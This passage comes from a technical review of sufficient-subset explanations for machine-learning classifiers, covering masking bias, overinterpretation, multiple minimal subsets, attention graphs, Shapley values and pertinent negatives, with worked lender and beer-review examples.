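If a model calls half of the clean scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5)+0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. The bias is zero if the proportions stay the same. Part of the shift can be legitimate, since a scan with its tumour masked ought to look healthy. But the shift towards "healthy" persisted when Sridhar and colleagues avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

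Their correction replaces the model's output scores $z$ with $Wz+b$ and leaves the model itself unchanged. They choose the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected predictions on masked inputs match the model's predictions on the unmasked inputs as closely as possible. If masking half of the patches adds about 2 to the "healthy" score of every scan, for example, subtracting 2 from that score removes most of the bias. They tested this on eight medical datasets, using ViT-B16 for images, the language model Llama 3.1 8B for text and the tree-based method XGBoost for tables. The correction often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. Using XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two of the three tables.

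This kind of bias can make sufficient subsets too large or too small. If masking pushes every scan towards "healthy", the patches that show a tumour may not be enough for the prediction "tumour", while almost any patches are enough for "healthy". Correcting the scores helps with both errors. But the resulting subset is sufficient for the corrected model, which can disagree with the original on the same masked scan.

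### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

Image classifiers can also be highly confident about masked images in which people see nothing. Carter and colleagues call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. They looked for it by computing sufficient input subsets for three convolutional networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

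The subsets had to keep the network at least 99% confident with all other pixels masked. On average they contained between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or about 25 of its 1,024 pixels, and they looked like scattered dots. Overconfidence only partly explains why the subsets were so small. After Carter and colleagues adjusted the networks so that their confidence better matched their accuracy, the averages for the two ResNets rose only to about 3% and 3.5%. The third network, VGG16, then rarely reached 99% confidence.

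They also kept only 5% of the pixels of every test image, choosing those that backward elimination removed last. The networks classified these fragments almost as accurately as the whole images. For example, ResNet18 scored 94.8% on the fragments and about 95.2% on the originals. Average confidence in the predicted class was 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points higher on the fragments than on the whole images. This is partly because the elimination procedure keeps whichever pixels leave the confidence highest. When the 5% was chosen at random, the networks scored 10%, no better than guessing.

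Four people attempted the same task on 100 images that the networks had classified correctly and confidently. They saw each image with 5% of its pixels, then 30%, then 50%, and their average accuracy was 19.2%, 40.0% and 68.2% respectively. People average about 94% on whole CIFAR-10 images. Four participants is a very small sample, but the gap between 19% and the networks' accuracy is far too large to depend on who took part.

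Carter and colleagues found the same pattern in Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. On average, 9% of a photograph was enough for 90% confidence. The subset for a pizza lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda it included bamboo, and for a traffic light it consisted of sky. In their example from a vision transformer, the subset looked just as meaningless. They also found overinterpretation in a network trained to resist adversarial attacks.

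### Shortcuts in the data or artefacts of the search

Carter and colleagues believe that the subsets reveal *shortcuts*, patterns that predict the class in a benchmark but have little to do with the object. Bamboo is a plausible example, since many photographs of pandas contain it. The subsets could also be artefacts of the search. An elimination procedure that tries thousands of masked images may find some that trigger a confident answer, even if the network did not use the remaining pixels to classify the original photograph.

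Their main evidence for shortcuts is a retraining test. They cut every training image down to its selected 5% of pixels, trained new networks on these fragments, and tested them on the fragments of the test images. The new networks did about as well as networks trained on whole images, which would be unlikely if the selected pixels were only a quirk of one network. New networks trained and tested on random 5% selections reached only 50% to 54% accuracy.

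The test shows that the fragments contain a pattern that a network can learn from the training set and apply to new images, so the original networks' confidence was more than noise. It doesn't show where the pattern comes from. Carter and colleagues chose the pixels separately for each image to support the class that the original network predicted, so the choice of pixels can encode that prediction for the new network, as in other retraining tests such as ROAR.

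Suppose each image came with a thousand coin flips, and someone kept fifty heads from each cat image and fifty tails from each dog image. A new network trained on only those flips would learn to tell cats from dogs perfectly, even though the flips have nothing to do with animals. A control using fifty randomly chosen flips per image would give chance accuracy, which would seem to confirm that the selected flips were special.

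The study's results suggest that something like this happened. Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on pixels selected using a different type of network.

| Network that chose the pixels | Accuracy of that type on whole images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
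| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The accuracy of a new network depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels. ResNet20 normally reaches 92.5%, but it reached 94.9% on pixels chosen by the more accurate ResNet18. Removing 95% of an image should not make it easier to classify, so the choice of pixels most likely encoded ResNet18's answer. Carter and colleagues interpret the same results as a sign that the signal in the pixels is valid for any type of network.

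Existing networks did much worse on each other's fragments. One ResNet18 classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting point, scored 25.8% on them. A ResNet20 scored 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns and that each network learns its own. The result fits the artefact reading at least as well. Two networks trained the same way on the same images should share the strongest shortcuts, but there is no reason to expect them to react alike to nearly blank images. Still, all three scores are well above the 10% for random pixels, so the fragments contain something that the other networks also respond to.

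The new networks also failed on whole images. Those trained on fragments chosen by backward elimination scored between 21% and 42%. Carter and colleagues point out that whole images are out-of-distribution for a network trained only on fragments. By the same reasoning, fragments are out-of-distribution for the original networks, which were not trained on them.

Part of the signal is certainly real, because sparse pixels carry a lot of information about the class even when they are chosen at random. Random selection can't encode a label, yet a random 5% of pixels was enough for about 50% accuracy after retraining, five times the rate of guessing. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on a random 10% of pixels reached 64.5%, not far below the 71.4% for selected pixels. But pixels scattered at random across a photograph also form a coarse picture of the object, so these results aren't evidence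 that networks rely on meaningless details.

Carter and colleagues also argue that the subsets matter in practice, because correctly classified images had larger sufficient subsets than misclassified ones. The networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which would normally make their subsets larger. Wu and colleagues found the opposite for proved subsets, but the two sizes measure different things. A large proved subset means that small changes to many pixels could overturn the prediction, while a small subset under masking means that a few pixels on an empty background are enough to trigger it.

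Averaging the predictions of several networks made the subsets larger, and so did *input dropout*, which randomly blanks a fifth of the pixels in each image. Dropout lowered accuracy on normal test images by one to three points and raised it by about six on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones. Carter and colleagues suggest that dropout disrupts shortcuts. But it also makes masked images more familiar to the network, and counterfactual training had a similar effect on sentence pairs, so the larger subsets are consistent with both readings.

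Changing the photographs themselves would be a more direct test. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of how networks change during training, argues that an explanation should predict what a model does when the supposed mechanism stays in place and competing shortcuts are broken. If bamboo is the reason for the label "giant panda", the network should be less confident in that label when the panda sits on a concrete floor, and should tend to give the same label to pictures of bamboo alone. Both tests use ordinary photographs, so the results would not depend on how the network handles a mask.

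Knowing a sufficient subset isn't enough to predict the first of these results, because sufficiency doesn't determine what happens when the subset's own features are missing. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* argues that a sufficient or necessary explanation alone may not show which features are important to a model, and proposes a definition that combines the two.

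### Blank inputs and stable paths

A classifier has to assign a class to every input, even an empty input. Luss and Dhurandhar (2021), in *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, trained a network to sort messages into twenty newsgroups and found that it assigned an empty document to the group about cars. It also assigned a message from the medical group about a relaxation device to the cars group. A method that deletes words as long as the class stays the same deleted every word of that message, leaving an empty explanation that was both correct and minimal.

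Luss and Dhurandhar argue that such a result doesn't show that the classifier is untrustworthy, only that the explanation is too sparse to judge it by. They propose to show a whole series of sufficient explanations, from the full input down to a small one. In *When Stability Meets Sufficiency* (2024), the published version of the paper, they describe this as adding stability to sufficiency. The series has the form

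$$x = \delta_0 \ge \delta_1 \ge \dots \ge \delta_N, \qquad \lVert \delta_i - \delta_{i-1} \rVert^2 \le \epsilon,$$

where every $\delta_i$ must receive the same class as $x$. The inequalities on the left mean that a pixel or table entry can only keep its value or shrink towards zero, so nothing reappears once it has gone. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps each step small.

These conditions rule out some of the subsets that backward elimination finds. One example is the small set of pixels that Carter and colleagues found for a handwritten 9, because the network's confidence dipped below the threshold before elimination reached that set.

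For the message about the relaxation device, the last explanation in the series kept seven words, including "bought", "new" and "use". These words suggest that the network associates buying and selling with cars, so the explanation is more informative than an empty list.

Some steps are large in practice, because the algorithm penalises large steps but does not forbid them. For one credit applicant, the age of the oldest account went from 207 months to 192, 175, 171 and 166, and then to 11. An earlier method that looks for a single small explanation had lowered it to 1 month, which Luss and Dhurandhar criticise as unrealistic.

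They also tested the method on 37 people with quantitative backgrounds. Each person saw a handwritten digit, the predictions of two networks, and an explanation from each network, and had to match each prediction to its network. Participants answered correctly 58.9% of the time with the series, 43.5% with LIME and 41.1% with the earlier method. The series shows people more images per question, and some of the difference comes from people answering "cannot tell", which they did mostly with LIME.

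The study shows that a series helps people tell two networks apart, but it doesn't test whether the networks relied on the pixels shown. Most images in a series are also partly blanked, so the doubts about unfamiliar inputs still apply, especially near the end of the series.

### Comparison with untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity that tracked the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some were bound to give positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks need a check against similar false positives. If a method also produces a convincing explanation for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, a convincing explanation of the trained network is weak evidence.

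The proposed check applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies, and gives each explanation a score $T$ for how well it fits. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{copies with } T \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Testing a large network therefore doesn't require thousands of comparisons.

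The paper tries this on *probes*, which are simple classifiers used to predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words of a review already reveal a lot about its sentiment, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies.

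These experiments don't cover sufficient subsets, and applying the check to them would need some care. A network with random weights may give nearly the same output for every image. The empty set would then be sufficient for its prediction, while a requirement of 99% confidence might exclude every image. Comparing subset sizes would therefore mean little.

Another comparison on the paper's list, shuffled labels, looks more suitable. One could train a network on the CIFAR-10 training images with random labels until it had memorised the labels. It would be confident about those images, although no pattern in them really predicted the labels. If backward elimination also found 25 pixels that kept this network 99% confident, the small size of the subsets in an ordinary network would not be evidence of a shortcut in the data.

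## Several sufficient subsets for one prediction

Even a subset that reflects how the model works may be only one of several. The lender's applicant has four minimal sufficient subsets under masking: job and savings, job and guarantor, job and long residence, and savings and guarantor. Many methods return just one. If the lender writes, "We approved you because of your steady job and your savings," the applicant will probably conclude that the approval required both, although the score without the savings would be 4, which is still enough. A full explanation would present all four pairs as alternatives.

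Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, describes a toy model that rates the taste of a beer from a written review. "Good" and "refreshing" are each worth 0.6, and two positive words together count only as much as the stronger one. The review "Tastes good, refreshing." scores 0.6, and either word is enough alongside "Tastes". The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each of the other two words. If the model had required all three words, each would get 0.2. Since "good" and "refreshing" have equal values in both cases, that equality doesn't show whether one of them is enough or both are needed. Camburu therefore argues that an explanation would ideally show every minimal sufficient subset.

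Under masking, however, the full collection can mislead in the opposite direction. Without the job, the applicant would score 3 and the lender would refuse, because the past default would still count. But masking leaves out the default, so the lender's list includes savings and guarantor, which suggests that the applicant could do without the job.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that in a monotone model, every sufficient subset shares a feature with every necessary one. So if such a model has two sufficient subsets that don't overlap, no single feature is necessary, because it would have to be in both.

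### How many subsets there are

The number of minimal sufficient subsets can grow exponentially with the number of features, $n$. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, derive the maximum from the fact that no minimal sufficient subset can contain another. By Sperner's theorem, a family of subsets with this property has at most $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ members. The limit is 10 for the lender's five features and about 63 trillion for 49 image patches. A classifier reaches this limit on an entirely green picture if it outputs "yes" whenever at least 24 of the 49 patches are green, because any 24 patches then form a minimal sufficient subset.

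Real image classifiers have far fewer sufficient subsets that differ substantially. Shitole and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and used beam search to find sufficient subsets. For VGGNet, an older convolutional network, they found an average of 1.9 subsets per image when no two could share a patch, and 4.5 when any two could share at most one. For ResNet-50, the averages were 1.7 and 3.4.

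These averages don't fit the paper's breakdown by image. In that breakdown, 79% of images have exactly one subset when no overlap is allowed, yet the paper lists two as the most common number beside the average. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the same group at Oregon State University, reports only that about 30% of images have more than one subset if one patch may overlap. "Two per image" is therefore probably too high for a typical photograph.

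Chockler and colleagues later ran the same search on ResNet50 and compared it with their own method, which isn't restricted to a grid. The table gives the results for 3,923 ImageNet photographs, with no overlap allowed.

| Search | What counts as the same prediction | Images with more than one subset | Average number of subsets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shitole and colleagues | At least 90% of the original confidence | 30% | 1.5 |
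| Chockler and colleagues | At least 90% of the original confidence, and the same top class | 48% | 1.7 |
| Chockler and colleagues | The same top class | 92% | 3.4 |

Relaxing the definition of "the same prediction" changes the number of sufficient subsets found more than using a better search does. The 90% rule can also accept a subset that changes the network's top class. If the network is 30% confident in a class when it sees the whole photograph, a subset that gives that class 27% passes, even if the network gives another class 50%. In the rerun, 6% of the subsets that Chockler and colleagues checked had a different top class.

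*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses the same beam search and 90% threshold, but with irregular image regions instead of a grid. It collects as many sufficient subsets per photograph as the search can find.

The number of minimal sufficient subsets is much higher when the features are concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) represents a concept such as "forest" as a direction in a network's internal activity and tests subsets by erasing all the other concepts. It uses a vocabulary of 200 concepts to explain why a VGG19 network mistook satellite images of lakes for pasture. A search limited to two concepts per subset found about 4 minimal sufficient subsets per image. A broader search found 195, and a third, which also tried subsets found for other images,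 found more than 10,000. These counts are lower limits and depend heavily on the search.

### Structured attention graphs

A list of overlapping subsets is hard to read, and it doesn't show what happens when part of a subset is missing. Shitole and colleagues therefore draw a *structured attention graph*. They choose three of the subsets the search found that overlap as little as possible and place them at the top. Below each one, they show the subset with one patch deleted, then two, and so on, with the network's confidence each time. They stop extending a branch when the confidence falls below 40%.

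One of their graphs concerns a photograph of the seashore that VGGNet labelled "shopping cart" because a fence in it resembles one. When the fence and its reflection are both visible, the network gives the label more than 83% confidence. With the fence alone, confidence falls to 52%, and the reflection alone isn't enough to produce the label. A single sufficient subset would have included both without showing that the fence matters more.

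Sixty engineering students took part in a test of structured attention graphs. One group saw the graphs, and two others saw heatmaps made by different methods. Each student answered ten questions about ten photographs, first without an explanation and then with one. A question showed two copies of a photograph with different regions covered, and the student had to choose the copy on which the network would be more confident of its original class. With explanations, the graph group got 8.6 of 10 right on average, while the heatmap groups got 5.4 and 5.3, which is hardly better than guessing. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the graphs raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, while both heatmaps lowered it slightly.

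In the full version, clicking on one of the two covered copies highlighted the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. Another 40 students tested reduced versions. One group saw the graph without the highlighting, and the other saw only the sufficient subsets at the top, with the highlighting. Both groups scored significantly lower than the students with the full version, although the group without highlighting still scored higher than the students who saw heatmaps.

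The second of these control conditions is the most relevant to sufficient subsets. It shows that much of the benefit came from seeing the network's confidence on incomplete subsets, and that a list of alternatives would have helped less. In an earlier version without highlighting, students spent 140% more time than with no explanation and did not improve significantly. Adding highlighting raised accuracy from 66% to 86%, but students still needed about 70% more time than with heatmaps.

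The task also suited the graphs unusually well. They show the network's confidence on partly covered photographs, and the questions were about other partly covered versions of the same photographs, so a student could often answer by finding the most similar picture in the graph. The study also used images with several sufficient subsets, which are the images that a single heatmap explains least well.

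### The same subset, different ways of combining evidence

Suppose two networks are fully confident about a photograph, and the same eight patches form a minimal sufficient subset for both, giving 92% confidence. The first network drops to 10% if any of the eight is missing. In the second, each patch adds 11.5 percentage points, so seven patches give 80.5% and six give 69%. An explanation that shows the eight patches is identical for both networks, even though the first depends on having all eight together and the second adds up their separate contributions.

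*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) measures this difference by counting *sub-explanations*, the smaller sets of patches inside a minimal sufficient subset. By definition, these sets keep less than 90% of the network's original confidence. The method deletes patches one at a time and counts the sets that still keep at least 80%, 70%, 60% or 50% of it. At the 50% level, the first network in the example has no sub-explanations. The second has 92, made up of 8 sets of seven patches, 28 sets of six and 56 sets of five.

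Jiang and colleagues call a network *compositional* if its confidence comes from many patches combined, so that losing a few lowers it only slightly. They call it *disjunctive* if a small set of patches is enough and a different set can replace it when it is covered. Either kind can recognise a partly hidden object. The researchers compared 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet images, using a 7 by 7 grid and blurring the patches outside each subset. The table gives averages per image for six of the networks.

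| Network | Type | Sufficient subsets | Patches per subset | Sub-explanations at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | Older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | Convolutional, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with design ideas from transformers | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
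| DeiT-S-distilled | Transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

ResNet50 and Swin-T have subsets of nearly the same size, but Swin-T has 24 times as many sub-explanations. Jiang and colleagues class Swin-T, DeiT-S and ConvNeXt-T as compositional, and the ResNets and the distilled transformer as more disjunctive. When they trained several of the networks three times from different random starting points, the large differences remained.

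To find the cause, they changed one design element at a time. *Normalisation*, which rescales a network's internal activity, mattered most. A network processes an image through many channels, each responding to a different pattern. *Batch normalisation* rescales each channel separately, while *layer normalisation* rescales across channels. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation cut the number of sub-explanations by almost 80%, from 3,090 to 673 in a version of ConvNeXt-T and from 4,276 to 943 in a version of Swin-T. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

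In the ConvNeXt-T experiment, both versions of the network had an average of 9.3 sufficient subsets per image, with 6.6 patches per subset before the change and 6.5 after. The number and size of the subsets therefore barely distinguish the two networks.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that with batch normalisation a few very active channels can dominate the prediction, and they observed this in the networks' last layers. The distilled DeiT-S has a fifth as many sub-explanations as the ordinary one, without a switch to batch normalisation, so normalisation isn't the only cause. Jiang and colleagues leave open which kind of network is better. Relying on a few local patches might make a network easier to fool, but a disjunctive network may stay more confident when part of an object is hidden.

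The averages need some caution. A subset of eight patches has 254 smaller parts, so 8.9 such subsets could have at most about 2,260 sub-explanations, far below Swin-T's average of 7,268. Unless the count includes the same part more than once, much of that average must come from images with much larger subsets, since a subset of 15 patches has more than 32,000 smaller parts. Jiang and colleagues note that all the networks behave similarly on many images.

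How patches are masked also makes a large difference. With grey patches instead of blurred ones, Swin-T's count fell from 7,268 to 1,374 and ConvNeXt-T's from 5,360 to 769, while ResNet50's fell only from 297 to 234. The three networks stayed in the same order, but Swin-T's count dropped from about 24 times ResNet50's to about 6 times. Swin-T's sufficient subsets were larger than ResNet50's with blurring but smaller with grey patches.

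Jiang and colleagues found an average of 7 to 13 sufficient subsets per image, depending on the network. Chockler and colleagues object that an image of a dog is unlikely to have thousands of explanations, but the thousands that Jiang and colleagues counted are sub-explanations, which are not sufficient. Chockler and colleagues also group the networks differently, with ConvNeXt close to ResNet50 and both far from a vision transformer, which had fewer subsets. They counted only sufficient subsets, and by that measure Jiang and colleagues also found ConvNeXt-T closest to the newer convolutional networks.

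The figures for compositional and disjunctive behaviour all come from image classifiers designed between 2014 and 2022, most with fewer than 30 million parameters, so they can't be assumed to hold for today's much larger models. Later work by Chockler and colleagues and by Canizales and colleagues confirms that one prediction often has several sufficient subsets. It doesn't test the effect of normalisation, because both groups counted the subsets and not their parts.

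### Choosing which subset to show

Someone has to choose which subset a reader sees, or leave the choice to the software. For the lender's applicant, the remove-and-verify loop can return different subsets depending on the order in which it tries the features. Every subset it can return is provably sufficient, so a proof of sufficiency is no reason to prefer one over another.

One option is to prefer the explanation that covers the most cases. Canizales and colleagues count how many images each subset of concepts explains and put the most common first, such as "harbour" for ships and "forest" for deer. Cooper and Amgoud's coverage rule can leave several minimal explanations that cover exactly the same cases. They keep one as a representative, and it may consist of a feature the model ignores.

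Preferring common explanations can also hide the most informative ones. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket". Two of the sufficient subsets they found include part of the racket, and each gives the label a confidence of about 0.23. A third consists of part of the player's shorts and gives 0.25. An auditor would learn more from the shorts, which suggest that the network may label tennis clothing as a racket, but a company selling the classifier would rather show the racket. Shitole and colleagues chose diverse subsets over representative ones, which makes an oddity like the shorts more likely to appear.

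A lender has the same opportunity. Suppose that favoring long residence disadvantages recent immigrants, and the lender would rather not draw attention to this. This applicant has three minimal provably sufficient subsets, and the lender can show the one made up of job, savings and guarantor. That explanation is true and would pass any check of sufficiency. The lender could not leave out residence for an otherwise identical applicant without a guarantor, whose only minimal provably sufficient subset is job, savings and long residence.

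A rule fixed in advance, such as picking at random among the smallest subsets, would stop the lender from choosing which subset to report. Giving the complete reason would too. For the original applicant, that reason is a steady job plus at least two of savings, guarantor and long residence. This works here because one short sentence can cover all three subsets. With thousands of subsets and no simple pattern, whoever writes the explanation still has to leave most of them out.

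## Weights, counter-reasons and missing features

Even the complete reason for the lender's approval leaves out the past default, which lowered the applicant's score by 2 points. It also doesn't show that the job counts three times as much as the long residence, or that the applicant passed the threshold by 2 points. A list of sufficient factors shows very little of how the lender weighed the factors for and against approval.

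### What the lender's subsets leave out

No minimal sufficient subset contains the default, under any of the three definitions of sufficiency. Under masking, removing the default from a sufficient subset raises the score by 2 points. Under random draws, removing it raises the chance of approval, because the default is then present only some of the time. Under the worst-case definition, removing it changes nothing. The smaller subset is therefore still sufficient, so the original one was not minimal. For the same reason, in any model that adds up points, minimal sufficient subsets leave out every factor that counts against the decision.

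A minimal sufficient subset also omits the features' weights. Job and long residence form such a subset under masking, and the approval fails if either is removed, so a reader can't tell that one is worth 3 points and the other 1.

Seeing all three provable subsets helps a little, because the job is in every one, while savings, guarantor and long residence are each in two. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) studies ways to turn such a collection into one score per feature. One such score, the *responsibility index*, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest subset that contains the feature. All three of the lender's subsets have three features, so the job and the long residence both score 1/3. The default scores 0, the same as a column that the model ignores.

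No score computed from the subsets alone can recover the points. A second lender could give 2 points for a job and 1 each for savings, a guarantor and long residence, ignore defaults, and also require 4 points. For this applicant, its minimal provably sufficient subsets would again be ABC, ABD and ACD. The two lenders would then have identical complete reasons for the approval, even though only the first counts defaults. But the first would approve someone with just a job and savings, who gets 5 points, while the second would give the same person 3 points and reject them.

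The margin is just as hard to see from the explanation. An applicant with everything except savings scores exactly 4, and the only minimal provable subset is job, guarantor and long residence. The original applicant can receive the same explanation despite having 2 points to spare.

### Reasons that cancel out

The convention for missing features partly hides the lender's default. Camburu and colleagues give an example in which a subset preserves the exact score but hides a reason against it. This time their beer-review model adds its scores for appearance, smell and taste, and limits the total to between −1 and 1. The review is "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste." Appearance scores 1, smell 0.6 and taste −0.6, so the total is 1.

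"Amazing" and "appearance" alone also give 1, and they are the minimal sufficient subset that Camburu and colleagues report. Under the model's rules, "amazing" would also be enough with "smell" or "taste", because the model attaches it to the nearest aspect word still visible. But no minimal subset contains "good" or "bad", so the explanation doesn't show that the reviewer disliked the taste.

The Shapley values do include every factor:

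| Word | Shapley value |
| --- | --- |
| amazing | 0.52 |
| good | 0.40 |
| bad | −0.23 |
| smell | 0.15 |
| appearance | 0.12 |
| taste | 0.03 |

A reader can see that "bad" counted against the beer, but not that the bad taste exactly offset the good smell, because "good" and "smell" total 0.55 while "bad" and "taste" total −0.20. The values also make smell look five times as important as taste, although the model treats all three aspects alike.

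The subset shows that "amazing appearance" alone produces the full score, so the rest of the review must have no net effect. The Shapley values show that some of the remaining words raise the score and others lower it. Camburu and colleagues conclude that a reader with both explanations can infer that these effects cancel out.

This works for the lender only if the subset preserves the exact score. Job, savings and long residence give a score of 6, the applicant's real score, so the guarantor and the default must cancel each other out. Job and savings preserve only the approval, and the other three features could have many different totals without changing it.

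The inference can also be wrong. A second model in the same paper scores only smell. It gives "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell." a score of −0.3 because of "peculiar", and the minimal sufficient subset is "peculiar" and "smell". The Shapley values are −0.29 for "smell", 0.26 for "Tastes", −0.14 for "horrible" and −0.13 for "peculiar". Neither "Tastes" nor "horrible" affects the smell score of the full review, although the reasoning above would suggest that they have opposite effects that roughly cancel. They receive values because hiding "Tastes" lets "horrible" attach to "smell". If "horrible" were replaced with "amazing", the score would still be −0.3, but the value of "Tastes" would fall to 0.02.

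Even without such artefacts, it isn't obvious what a feature's weight should mean. Another of their models returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." the minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". The value for "nice" is about three times the value for "very", although the model returns 0.9 for this review without checking for "nice". Nearly all of the value for "nice" comes from versions of the review in which "good" is missing.

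Camburu calls the Shapley kind a *neighbourhood* explanation and the subset kind a *pointwise* one, and regards the choice between them as subjective. A user study by Lundberg and Lee offers slight evidence that people find the neighbourhood kind natural. In the study, three people earned money according to the highest score among them, and the scores were 5, 4 and 0. Participants credited them with 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values, although the 5 alone determined the payment. But Camburu points out that the paper reports neither the number of participants nor the instructions they received.

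### Features that are missing

The absence of something can also be a reason. A doctor may rule out an infection because the patient has no fever, and an insurer may offer a low price because a driver has no prior claims. A sufficient subset can include such a reason only if the input has a feature that records it.

The lender's form has a column for defaults, so an explanation can include the absence of one. An applicant with a job and long residence and nothing else scores 4, and the only minimal provably sufficient subset is the job, the long residence and the absence of a default. If masking sets features to 0, an explanation can never include that absence, because a "no" in the default column is already a 0. Text is harder, because medical notes that never mention fever contain no word for an explanation to keep. Proofs for images partly avoid this problem, since a proved subset can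 include empty background pixels, as it did for the handwritten 2.

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proposes listing absent features separately from present ones. A *pertinent positive* is a minimal part of the input that is sufficient by itself for the prediction, and a *pertinent negative* is a minimal addition that would change the prediction. The paper's example is a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, which fit both flu and pneumonia. The diagnosis is flu because the patient has no chills and isn't coughing up phlegm, so those two missing symptoms are the pertinent negatives.

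To find a pertinent negative for an input $x$ of class $y$, they search for an addition $\delta$ that minimises

$$c\,\max\Big\{s_y(x+\delta)-\max_{k\ne y}s_k(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big\}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $s_k$ is the model's score for class $k$. The first term stops falling once another class leads by $\kappa$. The next two keep the addition small. The last uses an *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress and reproduce realistic inputs, which reproduces unrealistic ones poorly, so it discourages strange additions. A similar search that only removes things finds the pertinent positive. For one handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short line at the top that would have turned it into a 5.

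Dhurandhar and colleagues also explained a network that rates invoices as low, medium or high risk, and asked experts to judge the explanations for 45 invoices. The experts accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. They accepted 86.6% of the positive factors from LIME and 88.2% of those from another attribution method, which is one or two invoices fewer than for the pertinent positives. The experts found the explanations plausible, but that is weak evidence about what the network did.

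The method still omits evidence against the network's rating, as one of these invoices shows. The network rated the invoice as low risk, and the explanation said that the vendor was registered with the company, had a business identification number, and was not in a high-risk country. The company was also spending unusually heavily with this vendor, which counts against a low-risk rating, but the explanation left this out. The expert mentioned the spending anyway, saying that a high-risk country would have mattered because the amount was already high.

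Dhurandhar and colleagues deliberately leave out evidence against a class. They argue that someone who asks why an input belongs to a class wants the evidence for it, and that evidence against it is "of secondary importance". That may suit a person who wants to know what supports a rating, but not an auditor who wants to know what counted against it.

For the lender, pertinent negatives work well when an absence is decisive. Someone with only a job and savings scores 5, and a default would lower the score to 3. The explanation is then that the lender approved the application because the applicant had a job, savings and no default. The original applicant has all five features, including the default, so there is no absence to cite and the default again goes unmentioned. A clean record also goes unmentioned when a default would not have changed the decision. With all four helpful features and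 no default, the score is 8, and a default would lower it only to 6.

Photographs add the problem of deciding what counts as absence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Missing?* that black pixels can represent empty space in an image of a handwritten digit, but may be part of an object in a photograph. They look for absences inside the network instead. A unit *encodes the absence* of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's activation.

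Researchers tested whether some features suppress a unit by pasting a small patch into a corner of the 100 images that activated each unit most. In VGG19, random patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while the most suppressive patches lowered it to 0.94. The pattern was similar in ResNet-50 and much weaker in a vision transformer. Units that responded to one breed of dog were often suppressed by features of a similar breed. A network may therefore recognise a Border collie partly by the absence of Leonberger features, which no selection of pixels from the photograph can show.

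To make such absences visible, Hesse and colleagues compute attributions for a class on images of other classes, where the missing concept is present and gets a negative value. Similarly, the lender can look at applicants who have a default to see that it subtracts 2 points, a fact about the model that is missing from the explanation of an application without a default.

They also used this to correct a biased classifier of skin lesions. In its training data, every image of a benign lesion contained a coloured patch. A standard correction penalises the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. After this correction, the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions in images without a patch but only 17% when a patch was present. It had apparently kept using the *absence* of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising that as well raised the recognition rate for images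 with a patch from 17% to 43%.

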